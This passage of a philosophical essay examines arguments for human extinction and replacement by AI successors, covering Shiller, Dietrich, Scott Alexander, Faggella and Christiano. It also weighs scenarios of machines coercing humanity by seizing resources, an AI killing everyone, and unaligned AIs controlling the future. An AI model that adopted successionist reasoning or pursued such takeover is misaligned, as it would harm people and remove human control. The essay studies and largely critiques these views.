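His argument also suggests waiting. If life under machines did become unbearable, people could stop having children then, with much better evidence than anyone has today. If they stopped earlier and the forecast proved wrong, they couldn't reverse the choice once everyone was too old to have children. Waiting would be a mistake mainly if the machines later forced people to breed, which would make little sense if the machines wanted the space for themselves.

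### What care could repair

In an assisted extinction, machines would look after the last people, so it matters which losses that care could make up for. Food, medicine and order are private goods in Handfield's terms, and machines could supply all of them.

Scheffler considers the worry that the youngest people would grow old with nobody to support them, and imagines "preprogrammed caregiver robots" looking after them. He argues that if a lack of care were the whole problem, these robots would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths, and he doesn't believe they would. He is probably right that care wouldn't replace successors. But it would remove a large part of the harm, and people who were well fed, free from pain and among friends would keep most of what he thinks would still matter.

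Machines might also try to comfort people with a lie, such as a story about a thriving human colony on a distant planet. Scheffler's argument suggests the lie would fail even if everyone believed it. He imagines a choice between a real human future and a drug that makes us falsely believe in one. We wouldn't consider the two equally good, because we want our activities to be worthwhile as well as to feel worthwhile.

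Machines that took over people's projects could do more, because they would supply shared goods. Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters, not biological descent. If unrelated aliens happened to achieve everything we had hoped our descendants would, our lives would be no better for it, but heirs of another species could benefit us by continuing our work. A machine that had learned mathematics from human mathematicians and finished a proof they began might count as such an heir. Scheffler thinks nonhuman persons might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but less than the survival of human beings would. People like to imagine themselves at home in the world after their death, and he doubts that a world of nonhuman persons would allow this.

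Both could be right about different projects. The mathematician's loss might be small. The loss would be greater with a village choir, a family farm or a language, because the people who love them want other people to sing, farm and speak. The cancer researcher would have no use for an heir, since there would be no patients. The size of these losses also affects the philosopher Derek Shiller's case for replacement, which requires the loss to existing people to be comparatively small.

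*Unfinished Business*, a paper that develops an idea of the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's, argues that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. If people chose extinction and had time to plan, they could try to finish some of that business first. But they would have little reason to start anything that needed more than a few decades, so their most ambitious work would probably be the first to stop.

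Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that sufficiently large benefits to people alive now could outweigh the loss of future lives. How much machines would have to offer depends on whether total or average well-being matters. If the total matters, and extinction would prevent the 500 trillion lives that Sagan calculated, each of today's 8 billion people would have to gain as much well-being as 62,500 good lives contain, far more than any amount of nursing could provide. If the average matters, much smaller gains could be enough, because a short history of excellent lives can have a higher average than a long history of ordinary ones. Even then, the people who received the benefits might not be the ones who most wanted children.

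### Who could agree for humanity

To say that humanity should accept or refuse something is to treat it as able to make a decision. Finneron-Burns observes that "humanity" often seems to mean a kind of corporate entity that exists independently of the people in it. But humanity has no equivalent of a company's directors, who have the authority to close the company, and nobody has ever authorised the United Nations or any other body to end the species.

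A worldwide vote could not replace each person's consent, because no majority, however large, can give up someone else's right to have a child. Majorities may decide many things that a minority dislikes, such as taxes, partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try to win next time. People who lost a vote on extinction would lose the freedom to have children, and no later vote could restore the generations that were never born. Even if 99% voted in favour, the result would override 80 million people.

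Unanimous agreement would override nobody, but it would let a single person block the plan, and it would have to last. A girl born the day before the agreement could still become a mother forty years later. For the plan to work, she and every other child alive at the time would have to freely make the same choice as adults. Parents can consent to medical treatment that a child needs, but they have no general right to give up the child's chance of having a family. If machines could store embryos and build artificial wombs, the last generation could change its mind almost until the end. If the machines refused to do this, people would have reason to doubt that the extinction was voluntary.

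The most defensible rule leaves the decision to each couple. Nobody needs the world's permission to remain childless, and if everyone freely chose to, the species would end without coercion. On equivalence views, such an ending isn't bad if the last people live well, and Finneron-Burns's contractualism permits it on much the same condition. But a couple who decide against children consent only to their own childlessness. Even millions of such decisions aren't an agreement that the species should end, and they give nobody a right to stop others from having children. This rule permits a graceful extinction but almost certainly won't bring one about, because other couples may keep having children.

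The unborn can't consent, which matters more if births decline slowly than if they stop completely. At one child per woman, each generation would be the size of the previous one divided by 2.1, so the generations after today's 8 billion people would total about 7.3 billion (8 billion ÷ 1.1). Each of those people would be born after humanity had committed to extinction, with fewer young people around them than their parents had. If births stopped completely, no one would be born into that situation, but today's children would be the last.

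### Agreement under threat

Consenting under threat can be sensible without giving whoever made the threat a right to what they demanded. A traveller who hands over her purse at gunpoint chooses sensibly, because she would rather lose her money than her life, but the robber doesn't become the purse's owner. Likewise, a vote to have no children under an ultimatum from machines might be wise, but it would give them no right to the Earth.

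Consent can be valid even when the options are bad. A patient may agree to an amputation because the alternative is death, and her agreement is valid because the surgeon didn't cause the disease. If the surgeon had secretly infected her leg, her agreement would be no defence. Similarly, people who stop having children because they foresee a hard future, with nobody threatening them, might really consent to their own childlessness. This would be less clear if a company had built the machines that made the future hard and offered comfortable care to those who had no children. Even if it meant no harm, the company would be more like the surgeon who infected the patient.

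It can be difficult to tell an offer from a threat. The difference is whether people who say no would keep what they have a right to. If machines promised luxury to people who have no children and left everyone else as they were, this would be an offer, because those who declined would lose nothing. If the machines had already taken control of all the farmland and promised food only to the childless, this would be a threat, even if it were worded the same way.

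International law takes a similar view of states. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. Yet people have often kept the terms of a surrender, and with good reason, since armies that expected every surrender to fail would have to fight to the last soldier. An agreement to go extinct made under threat could likewise be worth keeping if it saved lives. But it would be only a truce, and would not give the machines a right to the Earth. If the machines later became weaker or kinder, people could start having children again without breaking any promise the machines had a right to enforce.

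### The comparison with assisted dying

Someone who recommends a graceful extinction may compare it to assisted dying. A patient with an incurable disease can prefer a peaceful death to an agonising one without thinking that death is good. She can't avoid dying, but she can have some control over how it happens, and it wouldn't be kind to tell her that accepting help betrays life.

Under laws that allow assisted dying, a patient's choice counts only if several conditions are met. In the Netherlands, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and that there is no reasonable alternative. Oregon's law requires repeated requests from an adult capable of making the decision, and at least one witness who won't inherit from the patient. The patient can change their mind at any point.

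Humanity's case falls short on most of these conditions. Doctors base a prognosis on many earlier patients with the same disease, but nobody has watched a species lose its place to machines it built. Humanity as a whole isn't suffering unbearably, and the dispute is over whether it has a reasonable alternative. The machines or their owners would inherit the Earth, so any advice from them that humanity should die out would come from an heir. Unlike the patient in Oregon, a population too old to have children couldn't change its mind without stored embryos and artificial wombs.

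The comparison with a patient who chooses to die early also misrepresents what people would give up. The patient loses some of her remaining life to avoid pain, whereas in a graceful extinction nobody has to die sooner. People give up having children and successors, so they are more like a couple who decide against having a baby because they carry the gene for a terrible disease. That decision can be wise and even admirable, but the couple make it for themselves, about a child who would be theirs, and on the basis of a test that doctors can repeat.

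A patient is also one person, who feels the pain, makes the request and gives up the time she has left, so if she decides badly, she suffers most of the harm. A species has no single will that could make such a request. If nine of ten dying patients begged for a peaceful death, a humane doctor might help all nine, but their requests would give the doctor no right to kill the tenth if she wanted to live.

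## The case for giving way to better successors

The philosophers Derek Shiller and Eric Dietrich think humanity should accept extinction and make way for machines even if it could survive. Shiller's reason is that machines could have better lives than ours, and Dietrich's is that they could behave better than we do.

### What Shiller assumes

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose, including consciousness, happiness, creativity, close relationships and free will, in whatever sense humans have it. Such machines could fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. Shiller thinks it reasonable to guess that genuine artificial intelligence will exist by the end of this century. His argument depends on the claim that machines could be conscious,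 which he says he can't properly defend.

The other assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy. As a result, we age and fall ill, want things we can't have, give in to temptation, and are cruel to people outside our own group. Shiller thinks an intelligent being need not have any of these faults, so designers could make creatures that are wise, caring, emotionally stable and permanently healthy.

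Designers could probably leave arthritis out of our successors more easily than aggression, which could return after the design was finished. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine robots that inherit the Earth with instructions to be kind, but warn that an energy shortage might still make them competitive and even predatory. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises a deeper problem, arguing that general intelligence tends to create risks to its owner's survival. If the danger comes from inventiveness, removing cruelty wouldn't help much. Any artificial system with general intelligence and the ability to act in the world would face the same problem, whatever it was made of.

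How long a machine civilisation would last matters because Shiller hopes for benefits that continue through many generations. If machines had lives twice as good as ours, in a population of the same size, but their civilisation lasted only a third as long, their history would contain two-thirds as much well-being as ours. There is little evidence for predicting how long either civilisation would last, since humans are the only technological species anyone has studied and we have not yet died out.

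### Duties to people who don't exist yet

Shiller then compares two moral principles. Under his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we shouldn't improve our own well-being if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we would lose comparatively little by doing so. Both apply even if our choice changes who will exist.

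He includes that condition because of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a country decides to burn all its coal. The decision changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people are born. After a couple of centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the country had left the coal in the ground. These people endure heat and floods, but if their lives are still worth living, they can't complain that the decision left them worse off.

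Most people still think the decision was wrong. Shiller doesn't commit to one explanation of why, but he argues that anyone who condemns it by appealing to nonmaleficence should also accept beneficence, because he can find no important difference between the two principles.

One possible difference is that burning coal does something to the future, while declining to create better successors merely allows a worse future to happen. Shiller doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing matters in itself. He thinks it seems to matter largely because people confuse it with the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it. Neither principle mentions intentions, and the people who burn coal don't intend the floods it causes.

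A rule that we mustn't lower well-being but needn't raise it requires a baseline. A neighbour's current well-being provides one, but people two centuries away have no such level, because each option produces different people. Since we can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less, a ban on choosing less amounts to a duty to choose more. Shiller considers using the present course of history as the baseline, but he doubts that history has a fixed course when so much depends on the choice in question.

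He also points out that nearly every large policy will help some future people and harm others. If we counted only the harms, we could hardly do anything.

This last argument establishes less than he needs. Benefits can make up for harms without creating a duty to produce more benefits. Parents may think a child's joys make up for the ordinary pains of growing up and still see no duty to have another child for the sake of more joy.

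One can also condemn the coal burning without accepting Shiller's beneficence principle, by holding that we owe whoever comes after us a decent life. Suppose a decent life scores at least 40 on some scale, and future people would score 20 if we burn the coal and 50 if we don't, while machines would score 90. Burning the coal then gives people less than we owe them, even though they wouldn't exist without it. Carrying on as humans at 50 gives nobody less than we owe them. The drawback is that this view gives no grounds for objecting to a policy that produces people at 50 when another policy would have produced different people at 90. Anyone who thinks that policy is wrong needs something closer to Shiller's principle.

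### From better children to a better species

Shiller compares replacement with a choice that some parents already make. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should choose a child whose life they expect to be at least as good as that of any other child they could have. If a couple has two embryos and one carries a gene for a painful disease, they should choose the other under this principle. Their choice cures nobody, because the two embryos would become different children.

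Shiller extends this reasoning to machines. If artificial progeny would have better lives than biological progeny, we should choose to have artificial ones. He thinks it doesn't matter morally that they would be made of silicon and wouldn't come from our bodies. Savulescu's principle would support most of his argument, but he adds his own because the benefits of replacement would extend beyond the next generation. A utopia that lasted indefinitely would give us a much stronger reason to act than one healthier child would.

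The comparison leaves out why the couple want a child. Savulescu's principle helps a couple who have already decided to have a child choose which one to have. It gives them no reason to stop having human children, and whichever embryo they pick, they will raise a son or daughter who can have children in turn. Shiller's extension may seem natural to people who would regard a machine as their child, but for others, creating a machine would be a different project from parenthood, however well its life went.

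Finally, like Shulman and Bostrom, Shiller expects that the land, energy and raw materials that sustain humans could do more good if we used them for machines.

Shiller therefore proposes the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that once we can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them our resources. If we declined, no particular machine would suffer, because the machines would never exist (the non-identity problem). We would lose a world that contains better lives, so the thesis has little appeal for anyone who, like Narveson, sees no duty to create happy beings.

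The bioethicist Timothy Murphy made a related argument in 2016, in reply to the philosopher Richard Kraut. Lavazza and Vilaça report that Kraut thought we should continue humanity indefinitely because human life could bring people such great benefits. Murphy objected that if the benefits are what matter, we should welcome descendants who would enjoy more of them, even if they moved far from human nature. This is a serious problem for anyone whose only reason for wanting humanity to survive is that future people would be happy.

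### How much Shiller asks for

Shiller places several limits on his thesis:

- **No force.** He offers no justification for replacing people against their wishes.
- **No suicide.** Humanity could end by having artificial children in place of biological ones, or could dwindle over many generations.
- **Relative comfort.** His beneficence principle applies only if the cost to us is comparatively low. He sees no reason why the last humans must feel despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.
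- **Freedom to have children.** He wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children, and he thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to make the final decision for themselves.
- **No firm duty.** He neither affirms nor denies that replacement is obligatory, and says that people who refuse may have done nothing wrong. He claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

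In answer to one objection he also allows that a token number of humans could continue in small communities.

These limits make his proposal much gentler than its headline claim, but they also make extinction unlikely. If everyone keeps the right to have children, a small minority with large families could rebuild the population. If token communities survive, the species isn't extinct, and humans coexist with machines that hold nearly everything. Shiller's reasons then support a smaller humanity rather than none, especially since people could live on a very small share of the resources once machines had spread into space.

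The ban on force also needs more support than he gives it. His principle compares our losses with the benefits to everyone who comes later. If those benefits last indefinitely, even terrible suffering during the changeover could be "comparatively" low. To rule out a violent replacement that ended in the same utopia, he would need a separate principle, perhaps that people have rights nobody may override for better results.

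### Imperfect, improved and varied humans

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that our imperfections give our lives depth. A climber values the summit partly because she might have failed to reach it, and a being that always got what it wanted might be happy but have no worthwhile achievements. Shiller grants that lives go better with some obstacles, but he finds it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If obstacles improve a life, designers could include them by making machines that die, gamble, or look for love and mostly fail to find it because of their own insecurities.

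That is a good answer to anyone who thinks human faults are ideal, but it gives the designers an awkward responsibility. Unlike a person, a machine with a gambling problem could blame someone for designing it that way, and it might not accept that its losses made its life more meaningful.

The second objection is that we could improve humans. Medicine might one day prevent ageing and even reduce cruelty. Lavazza and Vilaça note that Savulescu himself, writing with Ingmar Persson, has called for biologically enhancing people's moral character. But Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, especially when our faults arise from complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland.

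Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short blog post replying to Shiller, points out that humans were already living better by becoming more artificial before AI existed. Language and writing are artificial in the sense that people have to learn them, unlike breathing, and both have improved human lives without requiring anyone to be replaced. The post doesn't answer Shiller's point about resources, because literate people need as much food as illiterate people. But if improved humans could live as well as machines, Shiller would have to recommend extinction purely because machines needed fewer resources.

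The third objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. We protect those animals without checking whether their lives are as good as ours. Shiller replies that designers could create beings far more varied than humans, who all share much the same body and psychology. To those who care more about natural variety, he replies that humanity has destroyed much of it, and that machines could use part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more varied. His token communities would preserve whatever value the species has in itself.

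Some of these replies conflict. If it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, it is also unfair to keep a token human population for that reason. And it isn't clear who would be treated unfairly, since the people in those communities would otherwise never have existed. The promise to let land return to nature also fits badly with a footnote in which Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much, and devote the resources to artificial creatures.

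### Where a sceptic could resist

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his argument as a reductio, that is, as proof that at least one of its assumptions is false. He suggests three points on which they could disagree.

A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller finds this scepticism very reasonable, particularly about whether we could know, but he warns that it leaves the moral question unanswered. Anyone who relies on it would have to reconsider that question if science removed the doubt.

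A sceptic could also hold that humans have a value that machines can't replace. For example, machines could never be natural, if being natural means being the product of undirected forces. Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to make naturalness a chief virtue, and that bias explains much of our attachment to humanity.

Finally, a sceptic could hold that we owe future generations very little. Shiller calls this view extreme and says that few people accept it. But a sceptic could take the more moderate view that we owe future people a decent world but have no duty to ensure that its inhabitants are the best possible.

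*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics that covers both humans and AI, gives the most developed defence of the idea that humans have irreplaceable value. It warns of a "temptation of replacement", which it connects with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has a billion people with deeply fulfilling lives, and another has a hundred trillion AIs, or 100,000 for every person, whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, the AIs' world is better as long as each AI has more than a hundred-thousandth of the well-being of one fulfilled person.

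*Eigenism* gives individuals the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. It uses the Shapley value, a measure from the mathematics of cooperation. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the group could assemble. Suppose a group produces 10 units if it contains at least one of two identical machines, and 6 more if it contains a certain person. Each machine adds 10 when it joins before its twin, which is half the time, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 5. The person always adds 6, so her value is 6. With ten identical machines, each would be worth 1 and the person would still be worth 6, so adding copies wouldn't give the machines more weight relative to her.

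This approach gives a strong reason to reject a flood of copies, but a weaker one to reject what Shiller wants, which is varied machines with excellent lives. *Eigenism* adds that generic AIs would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. But machines that grew up among the last humans might share much of all three. The approach also has a worrying implication for people. If machines could do everything a person does for her community, her value on this measure would fall, even though she had done nothing wrong and her life mattered to her as much as before.

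A different reply is that we shouldn't make such machines. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's 2010 argument that we have a duty not to create machines to which we would owe anything. Such machines would take resources from those who already have moral claims on us, and might lead us to treat real people as less than human. Shiller could answer that his limit on how much we should sacrifice protects people alive today. But that limit would be hard to enforce once the machines existed and had claims of their own.

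### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that we might one day need artificial successors but reject the idea that humanity should go extinct to make room for them. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing beyond the Earth has value, life here matters on a cosmic scale, and human life most of all. They conclude that we should try to survive, and should prepare robots to carry on as much as possible of what is valuable about us only if a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus, made extinction unavoidable. Those robots might even restart biological life from its chemical ingredients. In a later reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they again consider a case in which Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life.

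Lavazza and Vilaça's position is easier to accept than Shiller's because their successors wouldn't displace anyone, but it doesn't refute his. They value humans as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and Shiller assumes that his machines would be all of these. If those qualities are the source of our value, better machines would have at least as much of it. To conclude that humans should still stay, Lavazza and Vilaça would need to find something valuable in humans that such machines would lack.

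Lavazza and Vilaça come close to Shiller's view in one passage. They write that if we could reproduce consciousness artificially, we could consider a major project to create successors with a more just and less violent society. They then call this unattainable today and ask who could decide on such a project without universal agreement. Torres associated their paper with "digital eugenics", but Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, answers that he and Lavazza advocate neither human extinction nor replacement by superior descendants. This fairly describes their main proposal, which is a form of insurance.

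*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, objects that even preparing successors as insurance may be premature, because the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI. The commentary also describes a "benign" extinction, a transition in which the species disappears but the individuals survive as posthumans. In Shiller's plan, by contrast, nobody has to die early, but everyone alive today still dies and only the machines continue.

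### Dietrich's argument from human wrongdoing

Shiller could recommend replacement even if every human were kind, as long as machines had better lives. Dietrich, writing in 2007, is more concerned with what humans do to others. He compares us to an asteroid because many biologists believed we were causing a mass extinction that could wipe out up to 20% of living species within thirty years. Nineteen years later, biologists have documented far fewer extinctions than that, although many species probably disappear before anyone describes them.

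Dietrich also thinks that people's cruelty to one another, including murder, racism, child abuse and rape, more than outweighs their heroism, art and science. He thinks evolution built much of this behaviour into us, so trying to reduce it through education will either fail or require draconian measures. In his view, our art and science used to justify our existence despite this cruelty, but they no longer do because machines could carry them on. He says we should build machines with only what is good in us, a "Homo sapiens 2.0", and then "exit, stage left".

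Dietrich relies on the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson for his account of child abuse. They found that having a stepfather was the best predictor of whether a child would be abused or killed. He compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill their predecessor's infants when they take over a troop. His account of rape relies on Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer, who argued that it is either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating. Dietrich cites the ages of most victims and attackers, and the occurrence of rape in every human society and in many other animals.

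Both bodies of work have met serious criticism. The philosopher David Buller argued in 2005 that official records may exaggerate the danger from stepfathers, because investigators are quicker to suspect them. Gavin Nobes and colleagues re-examined British child killings in 2019 and found a much smaller excess risk than Daly and Wilson had reported, which shrank further after allowing for the fathers' ages. Some excess remained, so the pattern isn't simply an error, but it supports the comparison with langurs less strongly. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry objected to Thornhill and Palmer in 2000 that many rape victims are too young to have children, which an adaptation for reproduction doesn't explain well.

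The phrase "adaptation or by-product" is also too broad. Reading is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, yet whether people can read depends almost entirely on teaching. Even if some violence is an adaptation, its frequency can change greatly. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe fell by a factor of ten or more between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to be a likely cause. An evolved tendency may be hard to eliminate, but laws, policing and customs can make people act on it far less often.

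In a later restatement, *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), Dietrich concedes that "we get better at being moral" but doubts that we can become moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish. This claim is easier to defend, since nobody expects education to abolish murder. It also makes the argument less urgent, because the choice is then between a slowly improving species and machines that nobody has built yet.

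Even if Dietrich were right about human nature, machines as good as the ones he describes would give us less reason to accept extinction. They would harm others only when they had to and would treat every living thing fairly, so they could live beside people, help prevent murders and protect the forests. Ending humanity by having no more children would do nothing to stop people now alive from committing crimes. Dietrich would have to show that humans would remain intolerably harmful even with these machines living beside them.

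### Choosing what is good in us

Dietrich thinks the machines will be possible because he accepts computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. He says that once we know which algorithms govern the human mind, we could carefully remove some of those that make us behave abominably. We could also program the machines with our best moral theories so that they wouldn't discriminate unfairly.

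Good and bad human traits may be difficult to separate. Parents who love their own child more than a stranger's draw the kind of distinction that can lead to favouritism and war, but few people would call that love a defect. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss Klara, the devoted robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, and ask whether a society of kind and submissive Klaras would be the best possible one. They think assertiveness and toughness sometimes help people live together. Because humanity would probably never agree on which traits to pass on, they suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning system. But somebody would have to decide what that system should count as a good trait, and people would disagree about that too.

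Moral theory is also unsettled. Dietrich himself expects that the machines won't know whether morality depends on an action's results or on its nature. That uncertainty would matter, for example, in deciding what to do with defective machines, which he says "must be dealt with". The two kinds of theory could disagree about whether to destroy a dangerous machine that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

Dietrich spends most of his reply to critics on whether such good machines would feel any wonder. Human science grew out of awe and mystery. People worshipped the sun long before they knew it was powered by fusion. The machines would be given a finished scientific outlook, and might find nothing deep or grand in the world. They would then have no inspiration for art or great science, and might become competent, contented caretakers. Dietrich connects this worry with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark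 that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless".

He answers that humans face the same danger as their own science advances, so replacing them wouldn't create it. He also thinks the machines would still find plenty to marvel at in philosophy. They would be conscious but unable to explain consciousness. They could see the world both from their own point of view and from no particular point of view, and would have trouble reconciling the two. Aristotle's biology is long out of date, but philosophers still argue with him as they might with a colleague. The machines might begin to wonder why such problems have lasted for more than two thousand years.

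This shows that a mind can have scientific knowledge and still feel wonder, as astronomers who enjoy sunsets do. But it assumes that the machines would be conscious, and it doesn't show that they would write songs or paint.

Dietrich has also defended a very different aim for AI. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues call the standard arguments for replicating human intelligence morally unacceptable. They want researchers to create diverse intelligences that complement people and can collaborate with them, which would require people to continue to exist.

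## Whether machine successors would have what matters

Shiller assumes that designers could build conscious machines with happy lives, and Dietrich assumes that they could build kind machines. If these assumptions are wrong, the future might contain machines but nothing that makes it worth having. People who gave up having children to make room for better minds would have made a terrible mistake if those minds felt nothing.

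### What to look for in a successor

The essayist Scott Alexander imagines two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully beside humans for a while, then leave to settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The AIs make art that we couldn't follow, argue about politics and build monuments to great robots. In the pessimistic one, an AI that is never conscious and whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, and whether he would call it catastrophic or basically fine depends on which parts of each story come true.

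He first looks for consciousness. He thinks its permanent disappearance from the universe would be a loss, maybe a total one. If we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But it may come with only a few of the many useful ways to process information.

He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model such as GPT can run at once, but a group of them working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. The reason individuality matters is less obvious. A single mind could still enjoy its existence, though it would have no friends and nobody to disagree with.

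Art, science, philosophy and curiosity are also on his list. Almost any goal would lead a machine to pursue some of these, since even making paperclips requires physics. But if people make art largely to impress one another, and enjoy music because of an accident in how the brain developed, machines with a different social life might do neither. Developers who trained an AI ruthlessly for one purpose might also train such interests out of it.

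Finally, Alexander cares about how the successors arrive. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes like ours, yet he thinks nearly everyone would want to stop them. He argues that if they mean to kill us, they aren't as superior as they think. The same argument would apply to a machine that displaced humanity by force, even if it enjoyed philosophy afterwards.

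Merging humans with AI might guarantee that the successor is conscious, but Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. People may not want to merge even if surgeons can do it, just as nobody wants a sword implanted in their arm. Merging would mean rewiring so much of a brain that it might no longer be the same person's. The human part might also stop contributing, as happened in chess. For about ten years after a computer defeated Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but after that the human partners added nothing.

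Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has a shorter list. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. It should be conscious, and it should be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis, or self-making. Alexander also wants successors to be conscious, but beyond that he looks for activities that people already value, while Faggella thinks that most of what is valuable is still undiscovered.

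Faggella's standard is less biased towards human tastes but harder to apply. Suppose machines cover a planet with equipment whose purpose nobody can understand. If we may not judge them by anything we recognise, we cannot tell whether they are enjoying something far better than music or pursuing a goal with no value.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* finds a flaw in successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machines to succeed humanity. Its supporters treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet they assume that conscious beings have an important place in the universe. Faggella could answer that consciousness matters wherever it occurs and that humans are only one kind of conscious being. This answer is consistent, but by his own standard the people alive now matter too.

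The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says instead, in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, that the successor should be a civilisation made wiser with AI's help. People could then keep examining what is valuable as they changed, so they wouldn't have to get the list right at the start.

Machine successors would also need to be able to sustain themselves. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* says it would be crazy to replace every human with a copy of the chatbot Claude 3 Opus, because the resulting system couldn't do this. The commenter can still imagine people one day thinking of their own copy of a much later Claude as compassionate, intelligent and poetic.

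### What successionists disagree about

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

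His guests had different hopes. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to transform people but hope some version of humanity will continue. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with us and then direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher at a major AI company was content for nobody to survive. He thought the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI learns from human writing.

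The researcher's reason is weak. A library also preserves human writing, but nobody would think humanity had a successor if only its libraries were left. A successor would have to be a mind that understands the writing and cares about something in it, and training on text doesn't guarantee that.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, instead says he has faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. If greater intelligence is the aim, it isn't clear why the successor would have to be conscious. Faggella would reject an unconscious machine however intelligent it was, so the two could disagree about whether a particular replacement was a triumph or a disaster.

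Samuel considers successionism influential and no longer fringe. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-designed AI. These are impressions from inside particular circles, and one symposium can't show how common the view is. But if the second claim is true, it matters how good an AI has to be and whether it has to share our goals.

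### Christiano on successors with their own goals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI has other aims, which could be horrible, dull or admirable. In a 2018 essay he considered whether we could be happy to see an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms.

Christiano counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the successor's future has to be more than 90% as good as the aligned one. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would recover about a quarter of the value that we would lose by failing to align them, but he was very unsure and thought more reflection could move his estimate to zero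 or above 90%.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's observation that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and argues that comparing them to the companies people create would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some remnant of profit that no longer served anybody, and it is far from obvious that this would be good.

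He also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI can suffer, in which case we ought not to mistreat it, and whether achieving its goals would be good. A conscious AI might want to fill the galaxy with pocket calculators, and we could have a duty not to torture it without having any reason to give it the galaxy. Over the long run, an AI's goals matter more than its own feelings, because those goals determine whether anyone else in the universe has a good life.

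Christiano nevertheless thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors. He offers a thought experiment, which he admits is an implausible way to build an AI. Suppose we simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We then tell its people about the real world and give them control of it. They run on fast computers, so they soon overtake us.

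If every civilisation handed its world to one it had simulated, each would lose its own world but gain one from the civilisation simulating it. That could be better for everyone than running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their old one, so we would test the simulated people first and hand over control only if they would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need about ten simulations to find one that did.

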